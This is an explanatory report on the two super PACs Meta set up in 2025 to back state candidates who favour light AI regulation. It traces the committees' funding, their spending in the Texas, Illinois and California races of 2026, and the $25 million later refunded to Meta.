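# Meta's super PACs for state elections: the California committee and the American Technology Excellence Project

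## Why Meta created two super PACs in August and September 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and builds its own AI models, created two political committees in the late summer of 2025 to help elect state officials who favor light regulation of AI. The first, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), works only in that state. The second, the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), works in the other states. Meta funds both from its corporate treasury, and both back Democrats and Republicans. Meta created them for the 2026 elections, when California would choose a new governor and most states would elect legislators.

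### What a company may pay for

Press reports call both committees super PACs, a term from federal elections (PAC stands for political action committee). *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), a law-firm memo from Political Law Briefing, describes a super PAC as a group that exists mainly to make independent expenditures, which are payments for ads, mail or other messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A super PAC may take unlimited money from companies, unions and individuals as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Meta's committees follow the same pattern in state races.

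The Federal Election Campaign Act, as the Federal Election Commission summarizes it, bars corporations from using general treasury funds for contributions or expenditures in federal elections. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the part of the ban that covered independent spending, reasoning that candidates have little reason to trade favors for money they do not control. It left the ban on direct contributions in place. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to groups that make only independent expenditures, concluding that contributions to them do not corrupt candidates either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, corporations may now contribute to these groups, known as super PACs, but not to federal candidates.

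Meta also has a small, ordinary federal PAC, founded in 2011, which can give to candidates for Congress because its money comes from employees. According to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, it gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, split almost evenly between the parties.

The federal ban on corporate contributions does not cover state candidates. California lets companies give to them up to a cap, while Texas forbids it. But the constitutional rule on independent spending also applies to the states, so a committee that does not coordinate with candidates can accept unlimited corporate money in either state.

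An early version of Meta's page on its political engagement lists META California and ATEP as "two newly formed Section 527 political organizations". Section 527 is the part of the US tax code that exempts political groups from income tax on the money they raise for elections. A super PAC can also be a Section 527 organization, because the term "super PAC" refers to how a committee may raise and spend money rather than to its tax status.

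### The fight moves to the states

Meta could have kept its attention on Washington if Congress had blocked state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, treats that vote as the background to Meta's decision. The advocacy group Issue One reported soon afterwards that Trump was preparing executive orders to keep federal AI money from states with restrictive AI laws, though such orders would leave those laws in force.

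So the states stayed free to legislate, and lobbyists have a harder time blocking bills there. A company that dislikes a bill can usually count on Congress not to pass it. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* pointed out that statehouses pass bills much more easily. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that Washington "is not the sphere of influence for AI policy anymore" and that the statehouse is now.

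California mattered most. Its legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in 2025, and the state had enacted 42 AI laws between 2015 and 2024, more than any other state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, drew the most attention that summer. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before.

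SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls it "very light-touch". Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The bill sets no standard that the framework must meet. Late amendments removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to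 $1 million per violation.

Meta expressed mild support for SB 53 late in the process. The committee's list of registered positions does not include the company among the bill's supporters or opponents. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that the company supports regulation that balances guardrails with innovation and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction", with areas for improvement (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). After Newsom signed it on September 29, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The law took effect in January 2026.

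Some of Meta's trade groups took a harder line. Six of the organizations that registered as opposed, or as opposed unless amended, are on Meta's own list of associations it worked with in 2025. They include the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which jointly objected to the revenue threshold, the whistleblower provisions and what they saw as $1 million fines for paperwork errors. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association later urged a veto. Meta says it does not always agree with groups it belongs to, and membership alone does not prove that it wanted the veto. Still, Meta had less need to oppose the bill itself when its associations were already doing so.

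### Two launches, four weeks apart

Meta announced META California on August 26, 2025, in the last weeks of the legislative session. Reuters reported that two of Meta's vice presidents for public policy, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, would be its principal officers, and that Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through it. That could make the company one of the state's largest political spenders before the governor's race. Rice said Sacramento's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation, block AI progress," and put California's lead in technology at risk.

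The committee's main targets were probably the next legislature and the next governor, not SB 53. Newsom could not run again, and his successor would decide on later AI bills. Critics saw the timing as a threat to lawmakers and to Newsom over SB 53, but Rice's launch statement named no bill, and a committee that buys election ads in 2026 could influence a September 2025 vote only as a warning. Meta also later praised the law, which fits poorly with the idea that the committee was mainly meant to stop it.

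ATEP followed on September 23, six days before Newsom signed. This time Meta hired outsiders to handle the day-to-day work, the Republican strategist Brian Baker and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report cited by Quartz (2025). Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland again spoke of an investment in the "tens of millions", but could not yet say which states the committee would start in.

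Rice justified the second committee by pointing to what Meta calls a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws. A developer that offers one model nationwide would have to follow every state's rules, and Rice said that inconsistent regulation threatened American innovation and investment. The complaint is common in the industry, and a company can make it without opposing any particular state law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also wrote to the California legislature that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it endorsed SB 53 because it expected AI to advance before Washington reached agreement.

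Meta cited 1,100 state bills to show the size of the patchwork, but reports differ on what that figure counts. Axios, paraphrasing Holland, wrote of 1,100 "tech policy proposals" introduced in 2025. CIO Dive, working from a written Meta statement, gave "more than 1,100 AI-related bills". The figure most likely refers to AI bills alone, since the written statement is probably more reliable than the paraphrase.

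On either reading, Meta's figure of 1,100 counts bills that legislators introduced, and most bills die. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, counted 345 state laws passed that year on all technology subjects. Even if every one of them had concerned AI, that would be less than a third of 1,100. The patchwork did exist, but it was much thinner than Meta's figure suggests. Quartz, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 38 states had adopted new AI laws in 2025 by late September.

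### Three aims, one of them about children

Axios reported at ATEP's launch that Meta had stated three aims for it: defending the American technology industry and its leading position, pushing for progress in AI, and giving parents control over how their children use apps and AI. The same themes had appeared in August, when Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* listed parental control of children's online safety among META California's goals.

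The first two aims are broad enough to cover almost any candidate friendly to the industry. Meta has a specific law in mind for the third, though it sounds like a general appeal to families. On its political engagement page, Meta complains of "a patchwork of different laws" on teenagers' safety online and asks for legislation that would make app stores verify a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child can download an app. Parents could then oversee their teenagers' apps in one place. The law would also make Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, responsible for the first check, rather than Meta's own apps.

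This complicates the description of the committees as a campaign for light regulation. Meta wants states to hold back on regulating AI, but it also wants lawmakers to impose a new duty on other companies over children's access to apps. A candidate could suit Meta on one issue but not the other, and the published aims do not rank them.

### How the design differs from Leading the Future

Others in the AI industry were also putting money into state politics that August. A day before META California's launch, the Wall Street Journal reported on Leading the Future, a new network of pro-AI super PACs with more than $100 million in backing. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would start in New York, California, Illinois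 and Ohio.

Leading the Future works in both federal and state races, so its main committee reports to the Federal Election Commission. It had reported raising nearly $76 million by the end of June 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举！政治代理人战争打响，行业未来由谁定义？* (2026). Almost all of it came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and Brockman and his wife. The network's Think Big arm works in Democratic contests, and its American Mission arm works in Republican ones. Meta later arranged ATEP similarly, with Making Our Tomorrow backing Democrats and the Forge the Future Project backing Republicans.

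The main difference is that Meta alone decides what its super PACs are for, while Leading the Future's several donors have to agree on its purpose. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, told Nguyen that nothing prevented Meta from adding partners, but that it would give up the control it had as the only funder. Rick Hasen, an election-law professor at UCLA, said that because Zuckerberg controls Meta, the committee lets him spend the company's money on his own political choices. Meta says on its page that its head of global policy oversees its contributions and that its executives' personal preferences do not influence them.

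Single-company super PACs were rare but not new. Uber had several, and Airbnb had set one up for New York City's 2025 mayoral race. Meta also tended to act alone, and had been the main funder of its own advocacy group, the American Edge Project, during the antitrust fights of 2022. Two of Nguyen's interviewees guessed that Meta's rivals had not wanted it in their coalition after Zuckerberg tried to hire away their researchers. Leading the Future did not answer when Nguyen asked whether it had invited Meta. Whatever the reason, having its own super PACs is useful to Meta because it wants app stores to check ages, and a coalition of AI investors has no particular reason to spend money on that.

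### What the committees must disclose about Meta

Because Meta's committees stay out of federal races, the public has to look in several places for records of their money. Section 527 requires a political group to notify the Internal Revenue Service when it forms and then to file regular reports. These list each donor who gives $200 or more in a year, with dates and amounts, and each recipient of $500 or more. In an odd-numbered year a group may report only twice, so a gift that Meta made in the autumn of 2025 could remain undisclosed until the end of January 2026. A group that works only in state elections can skip these reports if it already reports comparable detail to a state.

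California requires more disclosure and faster reporting. A committee must itemize donors of $100 or more and, in the 90 days before an election, report contributions and independent expenditures of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Its ads must name its largest funders, and a company that gives $10,000 or more in a year must file its own report. Meta therefore appears both as META California's donor and as a filer.

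In Texas, committees report their donors and spending to the Texas Ethics Commission, which publishes the reports. Committees on the regular schedule must file 30 days and 8 days before an election. The reports list the direct donor, so if Meta pays ATEP and ATEP pays one of its partisan arms, the arm's report can list ATEP as the source, and a Texas voter has to find ATEP's own filing to trace the money to Meta. Meta's website now makes that connection easier to find because its list of Section 527 organizations has grown from two to four and includes both arms. Meta also publishes its corporate political contributions there, but updates that list only twice a year.

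## How the $65 million was divided, and the Texas and Illinois primaries

Meta paid its two committees $65 million in 2025: $45 million to ATEP and $20 million to META California. According to a Politico report cited in *Meta Pours $65 Million Into Super PACs to Influence California’s Tech Policy* (Harikrishnan A, 2026), ATEP had spent just over $329,000 by the end of December, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers. META California still had about $19.7 million. ATEP's two partisan arms made the first large outlays in February and March 2026, when they bought ads in the Texas and Illinois primaries.

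### From Meta to the partisan arms

ProPublica's *California*, part of a database of Section 527 organizations' tax filings, lists the larger payment, $45 million to ATEP, on September 24, 2025, the day after Meta announced the committee.

Reports differ on when Meta paid $20 million to its California committee, though the date doesn't affect the $65 million total. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) dates the payment to July 2025, while the New York Times puts it in August. If July is right, Meta funded the committee weeks before announcing it on August 26.

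The $65 million also leaves out some of Meta's spending on state politics. CalMatters calculated that Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence California politics in 2025. That total includes the $20 million, at least $4.6 million for lobbying, and $5 million for California Leads, a separate committee that Google also gave $5 million.

Early in 2026, ATEP began giving money to its Republican arm, the Forge the Future Project, and its Democratic arm, Making Our Tomorrow. Both had started reporting to the Internal Revenue Service in November 2025 but received nothing that year. Between January and March 2026, each took in $2.75 million, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*.

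That money almost certainly came through ATEP. ProPublica's database lists two payments of $2 million from ATEP on February 17 and shows that ATEP gave $6 million, rounded to the nearest million, to other Section 527 organizations. The arms received a combined $5.5 million, which would round to the same figure. Meta's own total in the database is $46 million, but it would exceed $50 million if Meta had paid the arms directly.

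State filings are less clear on this point because they name Meta as the donor. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, which compiles Illinois campaign records, shows a single receipt of $750,000 from Meta on February 12. In Texas, Waltens, the senior editor of the news site Texas Scorecard, found that the Republican arm had reported $1.365 million from Meta in February. The arms seem to have reported the money's original source, so these are probably not extra payments. The Texas committee even filed under the name "Forge the Future Project with Meta", so a voter who found its report could easily have traced the money to Meta.

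Adding up what all four committees received therefore overstates Meta's contribution. By the end of March 2026, their receipts would add up to $70.5 million ($45 million, $20 million and two amounts of $2.75 million), but Meta had put in only $65 million. The other $5.5 million is money that ATEP received from Meta and passed on to its arms, so it is counted twice. Spending can be double-counted in the same way, because ATEP records a transfer to an arm as an expenditure, but the money buys no ads until the arm spends it.

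On that basis, the arms had spent about $2.05 million by the end of March, roughly 3 percent of the $65 million. The Republican arm spent $1.36 million and the Democratic arm $694,332. ATEP itself would have had about $39 million left, minus its own 2026 costs. Much of that never went into a campaign, because the committees returned $25 million to Meta that summer, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which cited the New York Times.

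### Twelve Republicans in Texas

Texas had few restrictions on AI for Meta to fight. Its legislature had passed an AI law in 2025, but *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a set of bans on particular uses, such as child sexual abuse material, unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm. The contested issue was data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Farmers and rural landowners had complained about them, and many residents feared higher electricity bills and strained water supplies. Legislative leaders planned to address the issue in 2027. Meta had a direct interest because it was planning a $10 billion data center near El Paso.

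The Forge the Future Project backed 12 Republicans in the March primary, one for comptroller (the state's chief financial officer) and 11 for the legislature. Lee puts the spending at $1.3 million, while the amounts Waltens took from the committee's filings total about $1.23 million.

| Candidate | Office sought | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | about $495,000 |
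| Trent Ashby | State Senate | about $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | about $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | about $152,000 |
| Cole Hefner | State House (incumbent) | nearly $38,000 |
| Cody Harris | State House (incumbent) | nearly $38,000 |
| Morgan Meyer | State House (incumbent) | about $29,000 |
| Helen Kerwin | State House (incumbent) | $27,000 to $30,000 |
| Pat Curry | State House (incumbent) | $27,000 to $30,000 |
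| Caroline Harris Davila | State House (incumbent) | about $23,000 |
| Lacey Hull | State House (incumbent) | about $21,000 |
| Janie Lopez | State House (incumbent) | just under $9,000 |

Hancock accounted for about 40 percent of the money, and the three Senate candidates together accounted for slightly more. The eight House incumbents shared the rest, about a sixth.

Hancock lost. Ten of the 11 legislative candidates won their primaries and went on to the November election, while the eleventh faced a special election in May. Lee does not name that candidate, but it was probably Ashby, Cook or Ligon, since special elections fill vacant seats and the eight House members already held theirs.

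### What the ads talked about

The press described the content of only one Texas ad, the one for Hancock. It praised Hancock's efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, and mentioned neither AI nor data centers, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). Nearly all the committee's money went through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm, which spent it on digital ads, mail and phone calls to likely primary voters.

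Ads that don't discuss AI are normal for the industry's political groups. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs by August 2026, and its researchers said most of them did not discuss AI (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The Texas Tribune found the same in Texas's congressional primaries and pointed to polls in which most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers nearby. An ad praising a candidate for welcoming data centers could easily have lost votes. Taxes and schools were safer subjects, and a committee can help elect a friendly legislator even if voters support the candidate for other reasons.

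The results are very weak evidence of what Texans think of AI policy, because the ad for Hancock was about taxes and schools. Republicans who voted for or against him after seeing it were not judging Meta's position on data centers.

### Four Democrats in Illinois

In Illinois, Meta worked through the Democratic arm, Making Our Tomorrow, which registered with the state on February 11, 2026, with Meta's Brian Rice as chair. It received its $750,000 the next day and began spending on February 18, about a month before the primary. It backed four Democrats for the state House: Paul Kendrick, Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade, the only incumbent.

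Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, a short automated news summary, breaks down the first $340,000. About $142,000 went to support Kendrick, $106,000 Braun, $49,000 Kearney and $43,000 Andrade.

Only Kendrick won, taking the nomination for a Chicago seat. Andrade lost the seat, and Braun and Kearney lost too. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called the result "a dismal showing" and put the cost at about $750,000, which is the amount the committee received. The committee had spent $561,032 by March 9, all through one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions. Its federal tax report shows $694,332 in spending for the whole first quarter, so even if all of that went to Illinois, the four races cost Meta somewhat less than the scorecard suggests.

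Three proposals gave Meta a stake in the Illinois House elections. According to Rallies, lawmakers were preparing to consider a tax on social media platforms, a two-year moratorium on tax incentives for data centers, and limits on the algorithms that platforms use with minors. The tax and the algorithm limits would affect Facebook and Instagram, and the moratorium would make it more expensive to build the computing capacity behind Meta's AI. None resembles California's SB 53, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models. In both Texas and Illinois, then, the pressing issues for Meta were data centers and its existing apps, although it presented the committees as a defense of AI development.

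The choice of candidates is harder to explain. Rallies also noted that several of the four had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centers. Meta may have thought their opponents were worse, or wanted goodwill from likely winners whatever they had said in the campaign. Meta says that a contribution does not mean it agrees with every position a candidate takes, and that it expects nothing in return. Electing one of these candidates would not have guaranteed a vote against the three proposals.

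### State races, not seats in Congress

Meta's Texas and Illinois spending went to state races, though some reports mistakenly placed it in congressional ones. Both partisan arms say in their tax filings that their purpose is to support or oppose state and local candidates, and all 16 people they backed in the two primaries were running for state office.

The confusion probably arises because other AI groups were active in the same two primaries. The Texas Tribune counted more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs for at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. More than three quarters of the money came from American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future. The rest came from two groups aligned with Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI safeguards and receives money from Anthropic. The newspaper listed Meta's $1.2 million separately, as spending on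 the comptroller and legislative races. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his congressional primary, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won hers.

By August 2026 the Tech Oversight Project had counted more than $20 million from the AI industry in state-level races, most of it from Meta and Google. That total combines several donors, so it does not measure Meta's own spending. Jenkins lists Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota as the main targets besides Texas and Illinois.

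### Why the win rates say little about influence

Ten of the 12 candidates the super PACs backed in the Texas primaries won, as did one of the four they backed in Illinois. These win rates don't measure the effect of the ads, which depends on how the same candidates would have done without them.

The way Meta picks candidates makes this especially hard to judge. The company has said that it prefers incumbents and open seats, and incumbents usually win their primaries. Eight of the 12 Texans were House members running for seats they already held. If the special-election candidate was one of the three running for the Senate, the other four Texans had two wins, one loss and one race still to be decided. It is also unlikely that less than $9,000 in ads decided whether Lopez kept a seat in the House.

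Comparing the amounts spent doesn't show whether the ads worked either. The Forge the Future Project spent by far the most on Hancock, who lost, and the least on House incumbents, who won. A statewide race costs more than a race in a single House district, and a committee has more reason to spend where the outcome is in doubt. These are more likely explanations for the pattern than ads that drove voters away. Hancock, whose primary was heated, might have lost by more without Meta's help, or by the same margin, and the result alone doesn't show which.

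Meta spent on only four races in Illinois, and at least three of them had another outside spender. American Future, a PAC financed by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, also backed Andrade, Braun and Kearney. All three lost, and these were the PAC's only defeats in ten legislative races, on which it spent more than $2.5 million in total. The losses are decent evidence that outside money could not rescue a weak campaign. They do not show that Meta's share had no effect, and certainly not that voters turned against the candidates because of Meta.

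Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs in congressional races support people who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." If Meta does the same in state races, its money would matter only where a candidate less friendly to the company would otherwise have won. A friendly vote in 2027 from a legislator it supported would not prove that the money had changed the legislator's mind.

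Election spending can also influence legislators when the spender's candidates lose. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told the same newspaper that policymakers generally will listen to an industry that has spent heavily and is likely to do so again, and that some may be afraid to anger it. Vandewalker was talking about Congress, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a state House race, where a much smaller sum can pay for a serious ad campaign. A count of Meta's winners and losers would not include a legislator who softened a data center bill for fear of such a campaign. Polls taken before and after the ads ran would better show their effect on voters, and the legislature's handling of data center bills in 2027 would better show their effect on policy. It would still be hard to separate the effect of Meta's election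 spending from that of its lobbying.

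## California, the refunds to Meta and the November 2026 elections

Meta's California committee, META California, backed the winner of the governor's race, and most of the legislative candidates the technology industry favored there also won. By then Meta had reduced its plans. In the summer of 2026, META California returned $3 million to the company, and the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million, almost half of what Meta had given it.

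### About $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra

META California spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former US health secretary, according to New York Times reporting cited by Anastasakos. Most of that was probably a single $950,000 payment to a pro-Becerra PAC, which The American Prospect (2026) reported in late May, 12 days before the primary. The magazine attributes the payment to Meta and doesn't mention the committee, so the two sums could be separate. But after the primary, El Reportero (2026) put Meta's total for pro-Becerra groups at roughly $1 million, which suggests the two sums overlap.

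California puts every candidate on one primary ballot and sends the top two to November, whatever their party. When Meta paid, a state Democratic Party poll showed the Republican Steve Hilton at 22 percent, Becerra at 21 and the billionaire Tom Steyer, a progressive Democrat, at 15. Becerra advanced from the June 2 primary and won in November (La, 2026, *What happened in California's election while you were sleeping*).

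Meta's money probably didn't decide the race. Steyer alone spent $213 million on his primary campaign, according to CalMatters (2026), almost 180 times what META California spent on Becerra. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, by the Phoenix Project, which monitors political money in the Bay Area, calls $1 million "a drop in the bucket" in a governor's race, though it can matter a great deal in a local one.

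The American Prospect suggested in an opinion newsletter that Meta wanted a future governor who owed it something, and that it preferred Becerra to Steyer. The timing fits both motives, since Becerra was already the leading Democrat and Steyer was his nearest Democratic rival. There is less evidence that Meta was rewarding a clear position on AI. In the press release *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*, Steyer for Governor complained that Becerra had given a "rambling non-answer" in a debate about data centers and AI regulation. An opponent's press release is weak evidence of Becerra's views, but Steyer's campaign would have been unlikely to make this complaint if Becerra had openly promised light regulation.

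Besides supporting candidates, META California gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each. These figures come from the top-donor lists of the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign finance regulator (FPPC, 2026). A housing bond has no direct connection to AI rules, and Anthropic wants stronger AI safeguards than Meta does, so the donations were probably meant to support housing or build goodwill in Sacramento.

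### Legislative races and California Leads

Becerra and the housing bond together account for about $1.8 million of META California's money. It is unclear how much of the rest went to legislative candidates, because news reports often describe money as Meta's without saying which committee spent it. For example, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by The Business Journal, says that a Meta-funded committee supported Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who won an Assembly seat. The committee could be either META California or California Leads.

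California Leads backs business-friendly Democrats. Unlike META California, which is Meta's own committee, it has several donors. Meta and Google each gave $5 million, and the venture capital firm SV Angel also contributed. The political operatives running the committee include Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Governor Newsom, according to *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026).

California Leads started with roughly $10 million. By the November election it had spent $17 million, according to Wolffe (2026) in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*. Meta may have given more than its original $5 million, though Google or other donors could have made up the difference.

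Much of this spending went into contests between Democrats. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) describes safely Democratic districts where moderates faced progressives. In such a district, a business group only has to help the Democrat it prefers, rather than persuade voters to elect a Republican.

California Leads and another new group, Grow California, made 30 percent of all independent expenditures on legislative races. Grow California spent $24 million, mostly from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Wolffe counted at least nine business-backed Democrats among the winners, and almost all the candidates favored by the new tech-backed super PACs won. These results are for the industry as a whole and don't show how META California itself performed.

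The clearest case involving Meta's money is Assembly District 67, in parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April, Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, had a solid lead over Mark Pulido, a Cerritos city councilmember, in internal polling. Between April 9 and the June primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two local cardrooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 on Briceño's side. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November.

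Briceño blames the outside money, and this race supports that view better than the Texas and Illinois results support any claim about Meta's ads. Internal polling gives an estimate of where the candidates stood before the spending began, and one side then far outspent the other. But internal polls are less reliable than independent ones, and Wolffe's figures do not separate Meta's share from other donors' shares.

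Heavy outside spending did not always succeed. In the North Bay, the union-backed Democrat Jackie Elward won an Assembly seat although a super PAC separate from Meta's, funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, had spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that the outside money became a central issue in the race. Political analysts told KQED that tech-funded groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts.

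### Lobbying and other payments in Sacramento

Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010. That was also more than twice the $1.8 million for Becerra and the housing bond. By CalMatters' count, Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the state in 2025, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. Google had spent $10 million the year before, partly to defeat AI regulation.

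In August 2025, Meta also gave $150,000 directly to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 incumbent legislators of both parties. It made 34 "behested payments", which are donations to nonprofits at an official's request, totaling $1.245 million. Newsom was among the officials who requested them. CalMatters counted nearly $30 million in spending by Meta in 2025. That figure seems to exclude the behested payments, since Meta's campaign contributions of more than $25 million and its lobbying already add up to about that much.

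The lobbying continued into the election year. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests tried to shape half a dozen data center bills. A company with Meta's budget has good reason to lobby as well as spend on elections, because lobbying can change the wording of a bill that is going to pass and election spending affects which legislators vote on it.

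### The $25 million refund

The New York Times revealed the refunds on October 16, 2026, less than three weeks before the election. The story probably appeared then because Section 527 organizations that report quarterly in an election year have until October 15 to file their reports for July through September.

| Committee | Received in 2025 | Refunded in 2026 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATEP | $45 million | $22 million (July and August) | $23 million |
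| META California | $20 million | $3 million (August) | $17 million |
| Both | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

So the two committees and ATEP's partisan arms could spend up to $40 million of the original $65 million, plus anything Meta gave later. Their actual spending may have been lower.

Known spending comes to about $4.5 million, or 11 percent of the $40 million. That includes ATEP's early costs, its arms' spending through March, META California's costs in 2025, and the support for Becerra and the housing bond. The true figure must be higher, since this sum leaves out everything ATEP spent after March and whatever META California spent on legislators. But it is unlikely to have been near the ceiling by late summer, because the Tech Oversight Project's August count of a little over $20 million in state races covered the whole AI industry, including Google.

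The refunds also limited what ATEP could spend on the rest of the campaign. After its first-quarter payments, ATEP and its arms had at most about $20.6 million for April through November, and less after paying ATEP's own staff and consultants.

### Possible reasons for the refunds

A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to explain further, so any account of the reasons for them is interpretation.

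Public anger over data centers is one possible explanation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the main AI super PACs sharply cut their spending on congressional races after the primaries. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece by two campaigners in In These Times, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 percent of voters called data centers a key issue in their vote for Congress.

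Meta could have had the same worry. Its Texas ad for Hancock avoided AI, but a safer subject doesn't help if the sponsor's name is the problem, and the Texas committee had Meta's name in its title. Still, Claypool was talking about other groups. Anger alone also doesn't explain well why ATEP returned 49 percent of its money and META California only 15 percent, since data centers were an issue in California too.

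A simpler possibility is that ATEP had more money than it could use. State legislative races are cheap. The Forge the Future Project spent no more than about $38,000 on any Texas House incumbent, and at that rate $22 million would have paid for almost 580 candidates. By August many primaries were over, and in a safe district an outside group usually has the best chance of changing the result in the primary. This explanation would also fit the smaller refund in California, where campaigns cost more and Meta had more at stake.

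A need to save money is the least convincing explanation. Meta was laying off 8,000 employees that spring, but its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so it took in an average of $25 million every hour or so.

Because the disclosure was delayed, whatever the reason, legislators who feared Meta's election spending would have still believed through the summer that it had $65 million committed, when more than a third of that had already been refunded.

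### Other states after March

Less is known about where ATEP was active after the Texas and Illinois primaries. Anastasakos reports that Meta's committees supported primary candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI legislation or moratoriums on data centers, but names only California. The committees may also have supported candidates in some of the other states that Jenkins lists as the industry's main targets, such as Georgia and Ohio, but that list is not specific to Meta.

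ATEP's November results are just as uncertain. Of the candidates its arms had backed in March, Paul Kendrick, the Democratic nominee for a Chicago seat, was very likely to win. The ten Republicans who had won legislative primaries in Texas ran in a much worse year for their party. The same national swing unseated several Republican legislators in California, so the ten Texans may not all have won.

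### The federal groups' losses

Most post-election coverage of AI political spending concerns Congress, where Meta's committees did not compete. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by Leading the Future or its rival Public First lost.

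These groups had pulled back before the vote. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Greg Brockman, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, reportedly canceled a planned gift of $25 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

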